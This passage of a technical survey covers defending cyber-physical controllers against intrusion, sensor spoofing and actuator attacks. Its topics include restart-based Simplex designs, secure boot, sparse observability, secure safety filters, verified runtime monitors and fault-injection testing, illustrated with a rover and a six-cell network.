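The researchers assumed that an intruder had already broken into each system, so they skipped the break-in and ran hostile code once the connections had opened.

On the real helicopter, this code stopped the primary or gave it false sensor values. In the most severe test, it turned off the fans as soon as each closed period ended. The helicopter never hit the surface, but in the most severe test it made no progress along its route because the backup spent all its time recovering from the previous attack. In the warehouse simulation, the hostile code ran both heaters at full power when it was 45 °C outside. The restart came before the room reached 30 °C, and the backup cooled the room back down.

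These tests are good evidence that the calculated times work for these two machines, but they don't test the assumptions about keeping the intruder out during the closed period. The software closes the connections only by not using them, which may not be enough if a network card or debugging port can write to memory on its own. An assessor should ask whether the hardware disables these connections and try to use each one during a closed period.

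The guarantee also depends on genuine sensor readings and on actuators that carry out their commands. It still holds if an intruder changes readings inside the computer, because the restart removes the altered software, but a restart would not stop signals from being falsified outside the computer.

### Why the same intruder can come back

A restart removes the intruder's software, but the clean copy of the control software still has the weakness that let the intruder in, so the same attack may work again within seconds. Storing the control software in read-only memory makes the weakness harder to fix, because someone needs physical access to the machine to install a correction.

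Abdi and colleagues' calculation assumes a new intrusion after every restart, so the machine stays safe under repeated attacks, but it isn't guaranteed to do any useful work. To make repeated attacks harder, the prototype changed the order in which it created and ran its tasks, so an attack that depended on a particular order might fail the next time.

Some systems restart at fixed intervals without calculating a safe time. This gives no guarantee, but it may still reduce the risk. If p is the probability that an attack causes damage within one interval, and the intervals are independent, the probability of damage after k intervals is

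1 − (1 − p)^k.

With hourly restarts and a risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the risk over a year is about 8%. This assumes that each hour's risk is independent, which is optimistic because an attacker can learn from each failed attempt.

Restarting at fixed intervals can increase the risk if a machine is most vulnerable just after it starts. Abdi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which successful attacks cluster around 30 s and 350 s after startup. Restarting every 20 s prevents the later group but repeatedly exposes the machine to the beginning of the earlier one. As a result, damage is more likely between 100 and 380 s than it would be without restarts. An engineer therefore needs to know how long after startup attacks are likely to succeed, as well as how often.

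Al Maruf and colleagues compare several designs by how long control is wrong or missing. One, YOLO (You Only Live Once), restarts periodically and varies its software each time, so an attack can't rely on the same weakness. Another, BFT++, runs several controllers whose software differs in layout or implementation. An attack that works on one should crash another, and the crash triggers recovery from a protected backup.

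BFT++ can recover faster than a full restart. In the worst case Al Maruf and colleagues report, control is corrupted for two cycles and takes another two to restore. On the rover, those four cycles would add 0.2 s to the reaction time, giving a threshold of 2.77 m, compared with 3.53 m for the restart design. But recovery starts only if the attack crashes software, so an intruder who changed a target speed without causing a crash could stay in control.

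### What secure boot adds

Restarting helps only if the stored software has not been altered. Many machines keep their software on a memory card or another device that the processor can rewrite, so an intruder can change the stored copy and remain after every restart.

Secure boot checks each piece of software before running it. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues apply this to restart-based Simplex systems in *Work-in-Progress*. A security chip checks the bootloader, the small program that starts the computer. The bootloader then checks the operating system, which checks the control programs. Each check compares a fingerprint of the software with the value its developer approved.

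When the researchers changed one byte of a stored operating system, the checks stopped the test board from starting it. Over 1,000 runs, the checks added an average of 28.56 milliseconds to a startup of about 5 s. That increase is small, but a 5 s startup would itself be far too slow for the rover, so the first priority is a short startup. If a hostile primary could keep accelerating the rover during the restart, the rover would need about 38 m of clearance at 2 m/s. With the 0.39 s restart used earlier, the checks would add 12 cm to the 3.53 m limit.

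The prototype used SHA-1, an old fingerprinting method. A product should use a newer one, such as SHA-256, because researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

If a check fails, the system locks. This is safe in Hounsinou and colleagues' design because the backup is on separate hardware. On the single-processor helicopter, locking would leave nothing in control, so an intruder who could not run altered software might still crash the machine by damaging the stored copy. To prevent this, the engineer needs either a second copy that nobody can rewrite or, for a machine like the rover, brakes that apply when the processor does not start.

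Secure boot also checks software only as it loads, so an approved program with a security weakness passes every check, and an intruder can exploit the weakness once the program is running. The checks make an intrusion temporary, and the restart timer limits how long it lasts.

### When an intruder attacks several controllers

The helicopter has one computer, but a building or power network may have hundreds, and an intruder can attack them in any order. Checking every possible order and overlap would be impractical. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, replace this with a single sum:

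c + ρ₁T₁ + ρ₂T₂ + … ≥ 0

The safety margin before the attack is c. For each controller, ρ is the fastest rate at which hostile commands could reduce that margin, written as a negative number, and T is the controller's recovery time. If c plus the sum of ρT over all controllers is not negative, the whole system stays safe however the attacks overlap.

Suppose two connected rooms share a safety margin of 2 °C. An attack on the first room's heater controller can reduce the margin by up to 0.01 °C per second, and an attack on the second room's by up to 0.02 °C per second. If the controllers recover in 60 s and 50 s, the attacks use up at most 0.6 °C and 1.0 °C. The total of 1.6 °C is within the margin, so the rooms stay safe. If the second controller took 80 s, the total could reach 2.2 °C, and the guarantee would no longer apply. An engineer can use this sum to decide which controller should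 recover faster. Badr and Al Maruf tested the method in a case study of connected rooms.

The result assumes that an intruder attacks each controller at most once before all of them have recovered, and that the next round of attacks comes only after the controllers have had time to restore the full margin. An intruder who can reuse the same weakness has no reason to wait. The engineer could enforce the delay by keeping the controllers' outside connections closed until the margin has returned, as the helicopter's computer does after each restart.

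## Protecting the sensor data and the actuators

Isolation and restarts protect the software on the rover's computer, but they don't help if the distance sensor reports 3 m when the wall is 1 m away. A monitor that is intact, correct and on time will still leave the primary in command, because 3 m is above the 2.04 m threshold. Many defences against compromised software don't cover this problem. Al Maruf and colleagues, for example, assume in their timing comparison that nobody falsifies sensor signals from outside.

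Engineers often protect sensor messages with a cryptographic signature. The signature proves which device sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the reading is correct. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which sound waves altered a motion sensor's readings. False readings produced this way would still be sent with a valid signature.

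An attacker may not need to falsify sensor data. Al-Eryani points out that phones can put a real load on a mobile network and report it truthfully. The monitor then receives accurate data and can respond, so protection depends on whether the backup can handle the load. Falsified readings are harder to deal with because they hide the true state.

### Two distance sensors or three

Suppose the rover has three distance sensors, each accurate to within 0.1 m, and an attacker controls one of them. The monitor can use the middle reading. If the wall is 2.00 m away and the sensors report 1.95, 2.05 and 5.00 m, the middle reading is 2.05 m. Whatever the compromised sensor reports, the middle reading is either genuine or lies between two genuine ones, so it is never wrong by more than 0.1 m and the threshold can stay at 2.04 m.

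With two sensors, readings of 2 m and 5 m show that one is wrong but not which. The monitor can still act on the shorter distance, which is safe as long as one sensor is genuine. However, the attacker can then stop the rover anywhere by reporting a short distance.

If an attacker controls two of three sensors, both can report a false 5 m and outvote the genuine one. Outvoting q false sensors takes at least 2q + 1 sensors in total, each of which an attacker would have to compromise separately. Three sensors that send their readings through one network adapter count as one, because whoever controls the adapter can change all three readings.

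### When the sensors measure different things

Voting works only among sensors that measure the same quantity. For other machines, engineers use a model. A linear one has the form

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

where x is the state, u the command and y the list of sensor readings. A and B describe how the machine moves, and C describes how the readings depend on the state. The attacker adds e, which can take any value for the attacked sensors and is zero for the others.

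The state is observable if the readings and commands over some period are enough to work it out. A distance sensor alone is enough for the rover, because its speed can be calculated from how the distance changes. With only a speed sensor, the state would not be observable, because a rover moving at 2 m/s could be at any distance.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves that the state can be recovered despite false data in any q channels if and only if the state stays observable after any 2q channels are removed, a property called 2q-sparse observability.

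To see why this property is sufficient, suppose two states each fit the data if some set of q channels is assumed to be false. The two sets contain at most 2q channels in total, so all the other channels fit both states. By the property, those channels determine the state, so the two states must be the same. If the property fails, an attacker who controls the right q channels can make two different states produce identical data.

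For the rover, the rule gives these results:

| Sensors | False channels the rover can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 1 distance, 2 speed | 0 |
| 3 distance | 1 |
| 3 distance, 2 speed | 1 |
| 5 distance | 2 |

No machine can tolerate false readings from half its channels or more. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that "almost all" combinations of A and C tolerate the most false channels possible, which is two out of five. But real machines are often exceptions. The rover with three distance and two speed sensors tolerates only one false channel, because its position can't be determined from speed alone.

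This can mislead an engineer who fits the model to recorded data. A tiny error in the fitted model can make the speed appear to depend slightly on the distance to the wall, and an exact test would then wrongly indicate that a speed sensor can locate the rover. In a network that Al-Eryani simulated, a fitting error of about 0.14% raised the apparent number of tolerable false channels from one to three. The engineer can avoid this by measuring how strongly a difference between two states shows up in the remaining readings, and counting it only if it is above a stated minimum. With a minimum of 0.001, the fitted model gave the correct number of tolerable false channels, which was one.

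The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the same channels throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic because estimating the state is usually much faster than taking over a sensor. But an attacker who has taken over several sensors in advance could falsify different ones at different times. The engineer should therefore count every channel an attacker could reach, not just those likely to be false at once.

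### What a Simplex monitor needs to know

Al-Eryani applied sparse observability to Simplex monitors, using a simulated ring of six mobile phone cells. The state is how far each cell's load is from its target, and a deviation of 1 counts as an overload. The monitor reads six channels from phones, which an attacker might control, and two from counters inside the base station.

Al-Eryani considers a monitor that switches to the backup only once the state has crossed its threshold. This monitor keeps the network safe against any attack on q channels if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable. The example network has eight channels and tolerates one false channel, while no eight-channel network could tolerate more than three.

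The proof assumes a linear model, no measurement noise, no reaction delay and a fixed set of attacked channels. It allows the attacker to control the primary as well. The "only if" half also assumes that the primary can drive the network into an unsafe state that the false data hide. When the primary could adjust only one or two of the six cells, it couldn't reach such a state. A machine that fails the observability test may therefore still be safe from this attack, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

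The monitor needs only the quantities that its threshold depends on, written Hx, which may be only part of the state. The condition is then weaker. After any 2q channels are removed, all the states that fit the remaining readings must give the same value of Hx. If the rover's only safety requirement were a speed limit, three speed sensors would tolerate one false channel, even though they couldn't locate the rover. Near a wall, Hx has to include both distance and speed, because the threshold depends on both.

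In the six-cell network, the weaker condition sometimes helped:

| What has to stay within its limit | Tolerable false channels |
|---|---|
| The load of every cell | 1 |
| The load of three neighbouring cells | 1 |
| The load of one cell | 2 |
| The total load | 3 |

Al-Eryani repeated the comparison on 32 networks. Limiting only the total load raised the number of tolerable false channels in 78% of them, but never in networks arranged as a one-way chain. But an engineer shouldn't choose a safety requirement because it is easy to monitor. A limit on total load would allow one cell to be badly overloaded while its neighbours were idle.

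### The value of a few trusted channels

An attacker with a collection of phones cannot change a counter inside the base station. Adding a third such counter to the example network made it possible to tolerate false data on all six phone channels, because the monitor can determine the state from three counters without using the phones. With only two counters, knowing that they were trustworthy made no difference.

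One trusted distance sensor would do the same for the rover. It has to be protected against physical as well as digital attacks, because a direct wire to the monitor protects the readings in transit but doesn't stop someone from misleading the sensor itself.

Engineers can't easily guess where to put trusted sensors. The system tolerated two false channels with two trusted counters in neighbouring cells, but only one with the counters on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns that this result could be reversed in another network, so the engineer must calculate the placement for the actual machine.

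Checking whether several programs agree cannot replace a trusted sensor. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents on how well their reports matched. When one agent was wrong, the monitor lowered its score from 1.00 to 0.02. But when all five correctly reported the false data from their channels, no score fell below 0.48 while the network left its safe set.

### Acting on the worst state that fits the data

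If false data leave several states possible, the monitor can test the worst of them, as it does for ordinary errors. Al-Eryani compared this rule with others under the same simulated attack on two channels, one more than the network tolerates:

| Monitor's rule | Left the safe set | Largest deviation (limit 1) | Switch to backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust one state that fits, chosen by the attacker | Yes, at step 16 | 52.9 | Never |
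| Fit one state to all the readings, as if none were false | No | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switch as soon as the fitting states disagree | No | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Switch when the worst fitting state crosses the threshold | No | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| The same rule, using the state at the start of the data window | Yes, at step 16 | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The worst-state rule kept the network safe and let the primary run eight steps longer than switching at the first disagreement. The monitor that did not account for false readings also kept the network safe, but it is not guaranteed to do so under a different attack.

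The calculation in the last row introduces a delay because it uses several consecutive readings to work out the state at the time of the first one. The monitor therefore has to predict forward to the present. If the rover's monitor used four readings taken 0.05 s apart, the result would be 0.15 s old, and at 2 m/s the rover would be 30 cm closer to the wall than calculated.

A monitor that follows the worst-state rule doesn't need sparse observability to be safe, as long as the true state is among the states that fit the sensor data. Sparse observability matters for availability, because without it the states that fit can be so far apart that the backup controller is always in control.

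Al-Eryani gives a version of this result for noisy readings. Suppose the noise over the data window has a total size of at most n. Let g be the gap between the threshold and the region where the primary should run undisturbed. Let s measure how strongly a difference in the safety-relevant quantity shows in the readings after the removal of 2q channels. False data then cause no needless switches inside that region if

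s ≥ 2n/g.

In the example, s is 0.913 and g is 0.1, so the network can tolerate noise of up to about 0.046. If the noise follows a bell curve, it has no maximum, so the monitor will occasionally reject the true state as inconsistent with the data. The probability of that error then counts toward the mission's failure limit.

The simulations are limited evidence for general claims because they compare results for one attack on one six-cell network. Al-Eryani asks readers to rely on the mechanisms rather than the exact numbers. The attack also requires an accurate model of the network. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the false data became detectable in 92% of trials. This makes the attack harder, but a safety case shouldn't depend on attackers having inaccurate models.

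### When an attacker can force the backup on

The worst-state rule lets an attacker decide when the backup takes over. On the rover with two distance sensors, one false reading of 1 m is enough to trigger the switch. In Al-Eryani's network, the attacker can force a switch by driving the real load up to the threshold while the false channels hide it. No monitor that reads only those channels can prevent that switch without risking safety.

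For the rover, a forced stop in an empty room only wastes time. Forced switching becomes dangerous when the safe set leaves out a hazard. A car's backup might brake to a standstill, which satisfies every requirement about obstacles ahead but takes no account of a lorry close behind. A drone's backup might land it on a road. An attacker can force the switch when such a hazard is present.

A forced switch can also be dangerous if the backup stays in control too long. A drone hovering safely under backup control will eventually run out of battery, so the proof that the backup keeps it safe "from then on" holds only until then.

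The engineer should therefore check, for every place and task, whether the machine would be safe if the backup took over at that point and stayed in command. If not, the engineer can keep the primary out of that situation, give the backup a better manoeuvre (such as pulling over), or add a trusted sensor.

### Finding one command that is safe for every plausible state

Full braking needs no sensor readings, but a backup that steers or flies needs them, and false readings can mislead it as easily as they mislead the monitor. One solution is for the backup to choose a command that is safe in every state that fits the data.

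Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, do this with a barrier function, h, like the one that Dean and colleagues used for ordinary measurement errors. Their filter makes the smallest change to the primary's command that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) for every plausible state x.

The constant γ is between 0 and 1 and limits how much of the remaining safety margin the machine may use in one step.

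They simulated a vehicle with eight sensors, two for each of its two position coordinates and two speeds, and let the attacker control three. Four possible states fitted the sensor data. The filter could not tell which was true, but it chose commands that were safe for all four, so the vehicle stayed within its limits. One of their conditions for designing a safe set in advance requires, in essence, that whatever the attacker can hide does not affect safety. Al-Eryani later applied this weaker condition to Simplex monitors.

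Finding the plausible states means trying every combination of sensors that might be giving false readings. Three such sensors out of eight give 56 combinations, but six out of 20 give 38,760. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids most of this work by calculating a cautious limit on the command directly from past data. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear machines and tests it on a simulated vehicle.

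The earlier sound-wave example came from the version of this work that has flown on a real drone. In it, Tan, Sundar and colleagues allow for noise up to a known limit by surrounding each plausible state with a small region and requiring the command to be safe throughout that region. The drone had to stay within 3 m of the centre of its flight area along each axis. With an ordinary safety filter, it left the area when the researchers replaced one position reading with a constant, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 m, but not when they added random noise. The secure filter brought the drone back inside and let it continue its route.

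These flights are encouraging, but they were an easier test than they sound. The researchers turned on the secure filter only after the attack had begun, so the flights show that the drone can return to safety, not that it stays safe throughout an attack. The second set of readings was also a copy of the first, although the drone carried a second set of sensors. Readings from two real sets would always differ slightly, which makes a false reading harder to tell from an ordinary error.

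Sometimes no command is safe for every plausible state, as *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) acknowledges. If a drone could be either at the left edge of its area and drifting left or at the right edge and drifting right, no single command corrects both drifts. In such conflicts, Tan, Sundar and colleagues' drone set its commanded speed to zero, which is reasonable inside a fixed boundary but not for an aircraft that needs speed to stay up. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) instead removes sensors whose estimates conflict.

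### Continuing the mission after an attack

Many machines can't stay in backup control indefinitely, so attack recovery aims to identify the sensors giving false data and continue operating without them. According to the survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), the system must detect the attack and also work out which components are affected and when the attack started, because only data from before then are trustworthy.

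In *Software-based realtime recovery from sensor attacks on robotic vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues replace an attacked sensor with a "software sensor", a model's prediction of the real sensor's correct reading. If the rover lost its distance sensor, it could take the last trustworthy distance and subtract how far it had travelled since then, according to its speed sensor. With a speed error of up to 0.1 m/s, the distance error would grow by up to 10 cm every second. The threshold would have to rise by the same amount, from 2.04 m to 3.04 m after ten seconds. If the attack had started before the alarm, the starting distance might also be false.

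Predictions like these work best when only one sensor gives false data. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) found software sensors ineffective when several sensors were under attack, so its method diagnoses which sensors are affected before starting recovery. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents a method that continually updates the probability that each sensor is under attack and turns off the suspect ones. The method can also make the machine probe for an attack, to help tell competing explanations apart. The paper argues that switching to a fixed, cautious controller can reduce performance more than necessary.

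*SpecGuard* (2024) trains a neural network to control a vehicle during an attack while obeying the mission's rules. In simulation, it recovered about twice as often as five earlier methods. On real vehicles, it used about 14 to 15% of the processor's time.

A success rate against a chosen set of attacks does not prove that recovery software is safe. In a Simplex system, such software therefore belongs with the primary controller, where it can keep the machine working while the monitor can still overrule it.

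### Who has the last word on the brakes

The isolated side needs to make the final decision on every command, as the protected check does in the design by Longari and colleagues. If the rover's motors accepted commands from a shared network, any compromised device on that network could override the monitor.

Signatures are more useful for commands than for sensor readings, because a command's legitimacy depends on who sent it. The motor controller can reject any command that the switch has not signed. It also has to reject old commands, even if their signatures are genuine, and apply the brakes if no valid command arrives in time.

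An attacker might still alter the motor controller itself, and then no command from the monitor would help. The rover therefore needs an independent cut-off, such as a relay that removes power from the motors and lets spring-applied brakes engage. The monitor must be able to trigger the relay through a separate wire, and the motor controller's software should not be able to close the relay again.

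### How much control has to remain

An actuator under hostile control can do more harm than a broken one. Suppose each of the rover's four wheels provides a quarter of its braking, 0.5 m/s², and a quarter of its acceleration, 0.25 m/s². An attacker who controls one wheel removes its braking and also makes it push forwards, so the rover can slow down by only 1.25 m/s². A cut-off for that wheel's motor would stop the pushing and leave 1.5 m/s². At 2 m/s, with the usual errors and a reaction time of 0.25 s, the thresholds are:

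| Wheels under hostile control | Threshold without a cut-off | Threshold with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04 m | 2.04 m |
| One | 2.87 m | 2.50 m |
| Two | 6.18 m | 3.42 m |
| Three | The rover cannot stop | 6.18 m |

These figures assume that the cut-off acts within the reaction time and that uneven braking doesn't turn the rover. The engineer has to allow for the worst case in advance, as with a sudden loss of braking force, so each additional wheel that an attacker might control makes the rover stop farther from every wall.

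Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, state the requirement in general terms. They divide the actuators into vulnerable ones, which an attacker may control, and secure ones. Their barrier function, B, is negative inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Near the edge, the secure actuators must be able to stop B from rising, whatever the vulnerable ones do and whatever disturbance occurs:

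min over secure commands, max over hostile commands, of dB/dt ≤ 0.

Garg and colleagues' system detects an attack by how quickly the machine is approaching the edge of the safe set. It estimates dB/dt from two successive measurements and raises an alarm if B is rising faster than a limit, which becomes stricter the longer the machine stays near the edge. The system can raise false alarms and ignores attacks that can't drive the machine out of the safe set, but they prove that it detects every other attack before the machine leaves the set.

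In a simulation of a four-motor drone with one motor under attack, the drone crashed without detection but stayed near its target height of 5 m and within its tilt limits with it, although it gave up control of its heading and spun. An earlier version that assumed a constant attack crashed the drone even without an attack, because the starting position did not meet that version's requirements.

The drone survived because its motors had spare thrust. If an attacker stops one motor, the opposite one also has to stop to keep the drone level. The other two can lift at most 55.4 N, and the drone weighs about 44 N. With another 1.2 kg on board, no control software could make the drone hover.

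The guarantee assumes accurate sensor readings, a known set of vulnerable motors and a known limit on how long each attack lasts. Garg and colleagues left simultaneous attacks on sensors and actuators for future work.

Attackers can also overpower a backup without tampering with any actuator. When Al-Eryani simulated phones that created a real extra load, the backup could handle two additional sessions per period but not five. The monitor received the true state and switched correctly, but the backup was too weak. An engineer should therefore state the largest disturbance the backup can handle.

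Stopping the rover may not end the attack, because the attacker may be able to start the motors again. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) requires a path from every state where the system detects an attack to a region where the attacker can no longer interfere. For the rover, this means the cut-off has to stay open until a person has checked the rover and reset it by hand.

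### Checking that the actuators obey

The monitor can detect a tampered brake by comparing the braking it commanded with the measured deceleration. If it commands full braking and the vehicle slows at only 0.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², it should trigger the cut-off. Motor current and brake pressure can reveal a problem before the change in speed does.

The rover may keep accelerating until this check is complete. If the check takes 0.2 s and the cut-off then brakes as hard as the normal brakes would have, the threshold rises from 2.04 m to 2.77 m. Triggering the cut-off at the same moment as the normal brakes would avoid this delay, but every false alarm would then cause an emergency stop that someone had to reset.

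The feedback is useful only if it comes from a sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with. A compromised motor controller that reports its own braking force can report any value that will pass the monitor's check. The speed reading should therefore come from a sensor wired directly to the monitor, preferably on a wheel that no motor drives. For the braking test before each shift, the safest check is for a person to mark the floor where braking starts and measure how far the rover travels before it stops, because this uses none of the rover's electronics.

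## Checking the monitor's code and testing the assembled system

The rover's threshold of 2.04 m comes from a formula for real numbers, but the monitor is a program that stores each number in a few bytes, reads its settings from a file and must handle missing readings. A mistake in any of these can make a correctly designed rover hit the wall, even if no part breaks and nobody attacks it. An engineer can avoid many of these mistakes by generating the code from the proof, and can look for the rest by testing the whole machine.

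### How a correct formula becomes a wrong program

To find the braking distance, the monitor squares the highest speed the rover could reach before the brakes act, 2,350 mm/s. The result, 5,522,500, is too large for a 16-bit integer. If the stored number wraps around to 17,476, the monitor calculates a braking distance of 4 mm instead of 1.38 m. The threshold falls to 0.66 m, although the rover needs 1 m just to brake from 2 m/s. A test at 0.1 m/s might not reveal this overflow, because at that speed it reduces the threshold by only 5 cm.

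Missing readings are another common cause. Many programs represent them with NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which every less-than or greater-than comparison is false. If the code switches to the backup when the distance is less than the threshold, NaN leaves the primary in command. If the code instead keeps the primary only when the distance is at least the threshold, NaN triggers the backup. A sensor that reports 9,999 mm when it receives no echo is more dangerous, because either version treats that reading as a safe distance and keeps the primary in command.

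Rounding rarely matters for distances, but it can matter for time. If the program stores the seconds since start-up as a 32-bit floating-point number, its clock moves in steps of 0.25 s after about 24 days. Two readings taken almost 0.25 s apart can then have the same timestamp, and the monitor may accept a stale reading as new.

A unit error can be harmless or can cause a collision, depending on its direction. If a replacement sensor reports centimetres and the monitor expects millimetres, the rover stops far too early. If the units are swapped, a wall 1 m away appears to be 10 m away.

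Correct code can also become wrong when the machine changes. Suppose a 40 kg rover starts carrying a 10 kg load. With the same brakes and motors, it can slow down at only 1.6 m/s² and speed up at only 0.8 m/s², so its threshold should rise to 2.30 m. If nobody raises it, the rover could hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

### Deriving the monitor from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive a monitor's test from the safety proof instead of writing it by hand. The engineer begins with a model of every choice the controller may make and how the machine then moves.

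A small robot driving towards an obstacle makes a good example. Its distance from the obstacle is d, its top speed is V, and its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The model assumes that the robot can stop instantly. The derivation then works as follows:

1. The engineer proves, in a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, that every run of the model is safe. Here, that means d never becomes negative.
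2. ModelPlex expresses the question "Could the model have moved from the previous state to this one?" as a logical formula. The formula is exact but too slow to evaluate while the robot is driving, because it contains loops, free choices and differential equations.
3. The theorem prover transforms it into plain arithmetic, and proves that any step that passes the arithmetic test also satisfies the original formula.
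4. At run time, the monitor only has to insert the current numbers.

For a new speed v, the main part of the robot's test is

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0.

The robot may drive if it could travel at top speed until the next check without reaching the obstacle. Otherwise it must stop.

Even a simple check is easy to get wrong when written by hand. In Mitsch and Platzer's main example, a water tank, the model sets a timer to zero at the start of each period, so someone copying the model might check that the timer equals zero. But the timer has been running by the time the monitor takes its next measurement, so the monitor should check that it lies between zero and ε.

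ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuators. A model monitor compares the machine's movement with the model. A prediction monitor checks whether the command would still be safe if the machine deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

The backup can replace a bad command before it takes effect, but a model monitor detects a skid only after it has begun, when the machine may already be unsafe. The prediction monitor provides a safety margin for this delay. Its guarantee requires known upper limits on the deviation from the model and on the time between checks. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to inexact sensors and to actuators that do not follow their commands exactly.

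### Turning the test into machine code

A ModelPlex test still uses real numbers, so, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, a computer cannot run it directly without error. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, close this gap with a chain of tools:

1. VeriPhy surrounds the unverified controller with a loop. The loop reads the sensors, checks the controller's command, replaces it with a safe one if necessary, and then checks how the machine moved.
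2. It replaces each real number with a pair of 32-bit integers that the true value must lie between. Rounding always widens the interval, and a result that is too large becomes infinity instead of wrapping around.
3. A comparison between two intervals can be true, false or unknown. If the check on a command is unknown, the loop uses the safe command.
4. VeriPhy writes the loop in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof, and compiles it for an ordinary processor.

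Computer-checked proofs connect these steps, so the safety result for the model also applies to the machine code if the remaining assumptions hold.

Bohrer and colleagues ran the result on a cheap wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. They measured time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, so multiplying speed by time gave distance without any conversion. In one test, a faulty controller jumped to full speed near an obstacle. The safe command took over when the robot was about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

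These tests also show how much the proof leaves to the engineer:

- **Sensors.** The proof for the compiled program assumes exact readings from correct driver software. The real distance sensor could be wrong by 3 cm and detected about 94% of obstacles. The researchers added a margin for the error, but it does not cover missed obstacles.
- **Actuators.** The robot needed about 2.5 cm to stop, not zero as in the model. The researchers subtracted this from the measured distance.
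- **Timing.** The proof allowed 220 ms per cycle, and measured cycles took between 180 and 220 ms. The loop can detect a late cycle, but only after it has happened.
- **Hardware and memory.** The unverified controller must be unable to alter the loop's memory, and the program must not run out of memory.

If the robot's movement does not fit the model, the loop ends and passes control to recovery code that VeriPhy does not verify. On the rover, that code should only apply the brakes. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that covers a wider range of models.

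An engineer who writes the monitor by hand can still verify parts of it. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) proves a control program correct for real numbers, then bounds the rounding error and proves that the result still lies in the required region. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen et al., 2025) reports that Astrée, which aviation and car companies use, can show that a program has no run-time errors, and that KeY can rule out NaN and infinity. Neither check would reveal a wrong braking force in a threshold formula.

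### Breaking each assumption on purpose

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately and observing what the machine does. The STPA list of failed switches is a good source of cases, and each assumption in the safety proof should have at least one. For the rover, the tests could be:

| Injected fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Add 0.1 m, then 0.3 m, to every distance reading | At 0.1 m, the rover stops in time. At 0.3 m, a second sensor reveals the error |
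| Frozen sensor | Repeat one distance with new timestamps | The monitor notices that the speed and distance disagree, and brakes |
| Dropped message | Delete one reading, then several, then the order to switch | The brakes act before the reaction time runs out |
| Processor overload | Fill the primary's processor time and memory budget | The backup takes over within 0.25 s |
| Dead backup | Stop the backup program before the monitor calls it | A separate timer applies the brakes |
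| Weakened actuator | Limit braking to 1.5 m/s² | The rover stops in time if its threshold allows for this loss |
| Altered monitor | Change one byte of the stored program or settings | The check at start-up fails and the brakes stay on |

The engineer should write down the expected result before each test. Otherwise it is tempting to accept whatever the rover does.

Tests should start the fault just before the rover reaches the threshold, and should be repeated with the fault starting at different points in the monitor's cycle. Freezing a sensor in the middle of an empty room and restoring it before the rover nears a wall tests very little. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes real-time tests of simulated car systems. A delayed accelerator pedal signal did no lasting harm during the first 120 seconds of a drive, but the same kind of fault caused unacceptable changes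 in engine speed between 175 and 375 seconds.

In each run, the engineer should record the true state, the monitor's estimate, its decision, when the backup took control and the smallest margin. The true state has to come from equipment outside the rover, such as an overhead camera. The margin is the true distance to the wall minus the distance the rover needs to stop. If it becomes negative, the rover has left the recoverable set.

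Recording only collisions would hide near misses. Suppose the rover is moving at 2 m/s, its last passing reading is exactly at the threshold, and the primary then accelerates. Its speed sensor is accurate. The results would be:

| Injected fault | Margin when the brakes act |
|---|---|
| None | 24 cm |
| Distance reads 20 cm too high | 4 cm |
| Backup takes over after 0.30 s instead of 0.25 s | 7 cm |
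| Both | −13 cm, and the rover hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s |

Each fault alone exceeds its design limit, but the rover avoids a collision because it isn't using the margin for speed errors. An engineer who tested only single faults and counted only collisions would conclude that both were harmless. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* also tested two faults together. A delayed engine speed signal combined with a stuck pedal signal took the system from safe to faulty behaviour.

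The first six faults in the list give 21 test cases, six with a single fault and 15 with a pair. Running each case at five starting distances and three speeds, with ten repetitions, takes 3,150 runs, most of which have to be done in simulation. Tan and colleagues, whose method for testing the effect of sensor noise appeared earlier, cut their testing effort by 24.1% by using stability theory to leave out unnecessary starting states.

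### Checking that the test tested something

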